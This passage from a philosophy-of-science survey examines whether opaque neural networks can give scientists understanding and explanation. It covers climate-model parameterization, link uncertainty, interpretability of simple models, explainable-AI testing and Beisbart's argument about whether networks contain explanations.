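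Kawamleh still has a point, because data about a climate that nobody has observed must come from a simulation. Scientists can leave the physics out of the network only if the model that produces the training data represents the processes well enough.

Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), in *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, are more optimistic. They judge models by their representational accuracy, their representational depth and how easily people can grasp them. A case study from atmospheric research convinces them that models learned from data can help with understanding, although they say such models seem at first either unnecessary or inadequate for it. They set two conditions: scientists must be able to argue from the model's agreement with background knowledge that it represents the phenomenon accurately, and they must be able to simplify the model enough to grasp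 it. The second condition requires scientists to understand the model, so even this favourable case gives the Negative Thesis little support.

Some climate scientists also hope that machine learning will make parameterization and tuning more objective. Jebeile, Lam and Räz, writing with Mason Majszak in 2023, reply that expert judgement remains necessary, for example to choose which error the training should minimize. They describe a neural network that made a climate model numerically unstable until the network's builders removed upper-atmosphere temperature and humidity from its inputs, a step the builders themselves called "a rather crude human intervention".

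### Conservation and warmer climates since then

Modellers can now build conservation laws into a network. The 2023 paper described networks that Beucler and colleagues designed to satisfy such laws exactly. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) mentions a simpler option, having the network predict flows between neighbouring parts of the model instead of separate rates of change. Whatever leaves one layer then enters the next, so the network cannot create or destroy energy in between. This improves physical consistency more than representational accuracy, because a network can conserve energy and still put the heat in the wrong place.

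Warmer climates remain difficult for learned components. According to *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models*, they can still give unphysical results when conditions differ substantially from those in training. Modellers can reduce this problem by choosing inputs whose relation to the output changes less as the climate warms, for example by combining temperature and humidity into a single measure of the energy in moist air.

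*CERA* (2025) presents another method for improving generalization and tests it on a simulated atmosphere above seas 4 °C warmer. There has also been progress on sea ice. FloeNet, a sea-ice network from March 2026, has a title that describes it as conserving mass and generalizing across climates. It is cited in *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026), which argues that reliable climate emulation requires success on data unlike the training data.

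Networks used for the same task as quantile mapping have a similar problem. *Machine Learning in Climate Downscaling* (2025), a review of work since 2010, finds that high skill on historical data often does not carry over to a changing climate. The review recommends testing new networks against quantile mapping and related methods, which many agencies still use.

A network that works in more climates has a wider domain of validity, but the fifth criterion also requires scientists to know where that domain ends. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) addresses this with a hybrid climate model that mixes parameterizations based on confidence estimates. This would improve the score on the fifth criterion if the estimates remain reliable in a warmer climate.

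Intelligibility has improved in at least one case. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) condenses what networks had learned about cloud cover into a ten-parameter equation that performs about as well as the networks. Without running a network, scientists can use the equation to work out how cloud cover should respond if the air becomes more humid.

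## Explaining the networks themselves, and whether science must wait for that

Räz and Beisbart argue that scientists need to understand networks better, but they say little in their reply to Sullivan about what that understanding would consist of. Räz takes up this question in the three papers he wrote alone.

### Which differences matter

In the 1970s the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that we explain an event by finding the factors that change its probability. Räz applies this idea to networks in *Understanding Deep Learning With Statistical Relevance* (2020; in print 2022).

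Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors follow 400 patients with a bacterial infection, 100 in each of four groups:

| Antibiotic | Strain | Recovered within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Susceptible | 90% |
| Yes | Resistant | 40% |
| No | Susceptible | 40% |
| No | Resistant | 40% |

Dividing the patients by treatment alone gives recovery rates of 65% for the treated and 40% for the untreated. But among the treated patients, those with a susceptible strain recover far more often. If the doctors put treated patients with a susceptible strain in one group and everyone else in another, the rates are 90% and 40%, and neither treatment nor strain makes any further difference within a group. Salmon calls such a partition homogeneous. The original four groups are also homogeneous, but three of them have the same rate, so he merges those three.

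Statisticians can describe the same grouping as a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic T is a summary of the data X. It is sufficient for an outcome Y if P(Y | X) = P(Y | T), meaning that the summary predicts the outcome as well as the full data do. It is minimal if any further shortening would lose some of this predictive power. In the example, let T be 1 for treated patients with a susceptible strain and 0 for everyone else. T is sufficient because it predicts recovery as well as treatment and strain together do. It is also minimal, since merging the two remaining groups would mix patients with different chances of recovery. Räz proves that homogeneous partitions and minimal sufficient statistics are equivalent in general.

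The connection to networks comes from the information bottleneck method, which looks for the summary T that minimizes

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

Here I(X;T) measures how much T retains about the input, I(T;Y) measures how much it retains about the outcome, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. In the example, a patient's full record takes 2 bits and T only 0.81, yet both carry the same 0.15 bits about recovery. Unlike a minimal sufficient statistic, the bottleneck can lose some information about the outcome if this shortens the summary enough. According to the framework's supporters, networks implicitly solve this problem during training, with the activity of an inner layer as T. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs, for example, would keep information about the shape of the ears and discard the colour of the sofa.

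Räz calls the resulting notion of explanation "general, mathematical, and sub-causal", which also indicates its limits. It covers the kind of summary that networks form, but not which features a particular melanoma classifier uses. A factor can also change a probability without being a cause. For example, a homogeneous partition of the pneumonia records would separate asthmatic patients from the others.

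Networks also may not do what the framework describes. Its supporters had reported that networks first learn to fit the labels and then compress the input, and that the compression helps them generalize. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that compression depended on the activation function of the network's units. It appeared with functions that level off at both ends. Networks using the more common rectified linear function mostly did not compress, but could still generalize well. Compression also occurred without the randomness in training that was supposed to cause it. These findings do not affect Räz's proof, which concerns only partitions and statistics, but the proof explains little about real networks if they do not form the summaries it describes.

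### Simple models, grasped in different ways

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) asks why some models are easy to understand. He considers only whether people can grasp the function from inputs to predictions as a whole, not whether it accurately represents the world.

A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

In a linear model, each input has a fixed weight, so a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. Someone who knows how the model behaves at one point can work out the rest. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives one prediction for each combination of answers. We cannot infer its behaviour for some inputs from its behaviour for others, so we have to grasp how the tree divides up the inputs as a whole before looking up the predictions. A tree can represent the antibiotic example with two questions, but a linear model cannot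 represent it exactly, because the drug adds 50 percentage points for one strain and nothing for the other.

Two kinds of model are more flexible but still fairly readable. A generalized additive model replaces each weighted input with a curve, and people can examine the curves one at a time. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) builds a model from bent straight lines and can multiply them together to capture interactions such as the one between drug and strain. MARS chooses between larger and smaller models by weighing accuracy against simplicity. Its penalty for complexity adds one part for the terms in the formula and another for the splits in the data, and Räz notes that no theory determines how to balance the two parts.

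Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions. These trade off against each other. A small tree may contain interactions among several variables and still be easy to follow, so we cannot rank models by interactions alone. Räz concludes that there is probably no single scale of interpretability, and in his 2024 chapter he adds that simplicity "has no formal characterization". The bounds that Wilson discusses do use a formal measure, how far a network can be compressed, but a network that compresses to ten kilobytes may still be far too complicated for anyone to grasp.

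Networks do badly on all four counts, but Räz doesn't think this makes interpretability a hopeless or meaningless goal. He compares it to mathematical proof. Mathematicians prove different propositions by different methods, but can still check whether each proof works. This also helps the argument against Sullivan. Räz and Beisbart only need cases in which learning something specific about a network improves what scientists can understand with it, not a scale on which networks score too low.

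### What a theory of generalization might explain

In the same chapter, Räz returns to the hope that a theory of generalization would help. Such a theory might show in which contexts networks rely on spurious features. He says we should consider what networks reveal about the world "genuinely explanatory" only in contexts where they do not rely on such features. The theory might even show what is common to the subjects where machine learning succeeds, and so when inductive reasoning works in general.

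The bounds discussed earlier could not expose shortcuts, because a model that relies on asthma as a sign of low risk can satisfy them. But Räz allows that the eventual theory may include knowledge about particular domains, such as which kinds of features networks handle well. Such a theory would have a better chance. To build it, though, theorists would need to know a good deal about the phenomena as well as the networks, and Sullivan could count much of this knowledge as evidence for the link.

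Current theory also does not closely match the networks that scientists use. For example, theorists have shown that training will not get stuck at a poor solution in certain simplified networks. Räz regards this as a how-possibly explanation of why training succeeds, because real networks are deeper and non-linear and may succeed for other reasons. The explanations that networks provide can have the same shortcoming.

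### Leads that scientists check in other ways

Such a theory might take a long time to develop, but Duede (2022) argues that science need not wait for it, and that philosophers who worry about opacity have neglected how scientists use networks. The argument relies on the distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream of a snake biting its own tail gave him the ring structure of benzene. Nobody had to understand the dream, because the evidence for the ring came from chemistry. A network can play the same role as the dream. In the two cases that Duede examines, the justification for the findings depends neither on understanding the network nor on its accuracy.

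Räz and Beisbart can accept this, since they already grant that networks are useful for suggesting ideas. They would add that the later research provides the explanation. But Duede's point limits what follows from their argument, because scientists may reach a complete how-actually explanation that they would not have found without a network they never understood. Opacity then mainly makes the search harder, because scientists have more trouble turning a network's prediction into a definite idea or discarding a bad lead early.

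Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, are more demanding. They agree with Räz and Beisbart that good evidence for the link is not enough. AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins from their amino acid sequences and is closely linked to large amounts of data, but it does not explain why proteins fold as they do. Boge and Mosig think that explainable AI, the field that develops tools such as saliency maps, can help to provide such explanations.

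They disagree with Räz and Beisbart, arguing that it is enough for scientists to know which features a network picked up, without knowing how it works. In their example from particle physics, researchers trained networks to distinguish signals from background. Giving a network extra quantities derived from physical laws hardly improved its performance, but statistically removing the same information from the data ruined it. The network had evidently learned those quantities by itself, though the test did not show how. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Räz and Beisbart count knowing which features a network uses as part of understanding the model. On either view, scientists need to know more than that the network predicts well.

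Boge and Mosig's main condition is that researchers test any explanation based on such tools against new evidence. In one study, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognize images of tumours and mapped the regions that influenced its classifications. These regions might contain cancer cells, or they might just be bright. The researchers stained the tissue to see where the tumours were, and the results fitted the first hypothesis.

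Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, which runs from −1 to 1. Leaving out the background evidence, it is

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

Suppose the two hypotheses about the tumour images are equally likely at first, and the stain has a 95% chance of matching the map if the network tracks cancer cells but only a 10% chance if it tracks brightness. If the stain matches, the cancer-cell hypothesis scores 0.89 and the brightness hypothesis −0.82, and the probability of the cancer-cell hypothesis rises from 50% to about 90%.

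Boge and Mosig acknowledge that this test explains the network's classifications rather than cancer. In another of their cases, a network's maps highlighted mucus-rich regions in one type of tumour, but biologists already knew a mechanism that accounted for them, so the explanation came almost entirely from prior knowledge. A study of drug compounds comes closer to a finding about the world. Researchers trained classifiers to recognize compounds that act on two biological targets, then tested them on a different pair of targets, where they typically did no better than guessing. This suggests that no general structural feature makes a compound act on two targets, and the researchers reached this conclusion without looking inside the classifiers.

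### What kind of uncertainty?

Sullivan's 2022 chapter, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, says more about how much of a model scientists need to know. It replies to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech and does not mention Räz and Beisbart. Tamir and Shech had distinguished details that never matter, such as the colour of the ink on a map, from details that can matter, such as how the places on it are connected.

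Sullivan doubts there is a difference in kind. A program that draws a subway map has to get the connections between stations right, but it can compute them in various ways. Each step consists of smaller steps, and at every level the lower ones count as implementation. Which of them matter depends on what someone wants to understand. Even the programming language may matter to someone who wants to know why a program crashes.

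This makes Sullivan's position more flexible than the comparison with factorials suggested. She says she never meant to specify which levels of a model scientists must know about, and that which features a model treats as important can matter when scientists try to reduce link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart similarly argue that establishing the link often requires a better understanding of the model. Sullivan still maintains that in actual cases scientists generally know enough about the model at a high level, so the remaining problem is external. The later audit of melanoma classifiers counts against this, at least for the network she considered her best case.

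She also repeats that most machine learning models provide only how-possibly explanations, which other research has to confirm. In the pneumonia case, she says, the network found a real empirical connection, but that connection reflected the hospitals' existing treatment and so did not represent what the researchers wanted to know.

Jensen (2026, first circulated in 2025) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that "link uncertainty" is the wrong name for this kind of problem. Schelling invented his rule and then needed evidence that it applied to real cities, whereas a network has an empirical basis from the start because it learns from data about the phenomenon. Scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies the network has found, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. Jensen therefore compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity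 without identifying its cause. Kepler's laws, for example, described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

This description fits the pneumonia case well. Jensen also thinks that Sullivan overstates how much these models contribute to explanations, which supports Räz and Beisbart's conclusion but not their diagnosis. If the main obstacle is ignorance of mechanisms in the world, understanding the network better will help only when it points to those mechanisms. Scientists who use a network also may not know which regularity it has found, unlike with Kepler's laws, which are short enough for anyone to read.

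### Does the network contain an explanation?

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) changes the basis of the case he made with Räz. In their joint paper, they worried that a network might succeed by relying on spurious correlations. Beisbart now asks whether a network contains an explanation at all.

Beisbart holds that scientists have explanatory understanding only if they have a largely correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and can reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. He applies this to what he calls the "simple setting", in which a scientist trains a network without drawing on much knowledge of the subject and uses it to make a prediction. His example is a set of 32 weather networks whose forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although their builders used almost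 no meteorology.

Suppose that such a network predicts a storm. Beisbart restates what it does as an argument:

1. The atmosphere now has the values given in the input.
2. Its later values depend on the present ones in the way described by f, the function that the network computes.
3. So the atmosphere will have the values given in the output.

To explain the storm, this has to do something more, such as state a law of nature, identify causes, describe a mechanism, or use a pattern of reasoning that unifies many different phenomena. The second premise does not obviously do any of these. It might break down into several assumptions, one of which is a law, in which case the network contains an explanation. But scientists who only know how to train and run the network cannot tell whether it does, so they have no explanation to accept or reason with, even if the network contains one.

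Conventional weather simulations can also be too complicated to follow, but scientists know that these simulations contain the laws of fluid motion because programmers wrote the laws into them. Complexity is therefore only part of the trouble with networks. Scientists also lack a description of what the network does in terms of the weather rather than units and weights.

Sometimes researchers can provide such a description. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then used a program that searches for short formulas to show that the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built the network so that certain parts represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

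Beisbart's argument is also a problem for Räz's hope about generalization. A network that avoids every spurious correlation may still track only reliable correlations, which explain nothing by themselves. Low link uncertainty does not solve this problem, because even strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations does not show that it contains an explanation. Beisbart accepts that success over an extremely broad range of cases might show that a network tracks laws or causes, but he thinks present networks are too narrow for this.

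Scientists might let the network do the reasoning for them by changing the input and seeing what happens, which is how Jebeile, Lam and Räz measure the intelligibility of climate models. Beisbart replies that any understanding would then belong to the scientist and the computer together, and that the scientist would still have no explanation. With practice, someone might learn to anticipate the network's predictions without running it, which Beisbart counts as a degree of objectual understanding.

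### Finding causes by changing the input

Outside the simple setting, Beisbart is more optimistic. Knüsel and Baumberger used a random forest trained on global temperatures and on the factors that alter the Earth's energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only when the human contribution was included. If the model is accurate, this supports the conclusion that human activity is at least a partial cause of the warming. Beisbart says that a network could give similar results. He also cites cosmologists who ran a network many times to find out which properties of the universe lead to the observed distribution of matter.

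The method only works if nothing else that matters changes along with the input. In the invented hospital from the pneumonia example, a researcher who changed an entry from "asthma" to "no asthma" would see the predicted risk of death rise from 5% to 11%, and might conclude that asthma protects people. But the model has no input for intensive care. To rule out such errors, researchers already need to know a lot about the correct explanation. Even when the method succeeds, it identifies a cause but not the law or mechanism that connects that cause to its effect. Climate scientists know from physics how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and could not have learned this from the random forest.

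Beisbart adds that researchers who use this method need to know that the network gets the relevant correlations right and that no important cause is missing from the inputs. They do not need detailed knowledge of its inner workings. This concedes a lot to Sullivan, because both requirements concern the relation between the model and the world. Her Negative Thesis may well be true for finding individual causes in this way. Beisbart's objection still holds where scientists want the network itself to supply the explanation, as a theory would.
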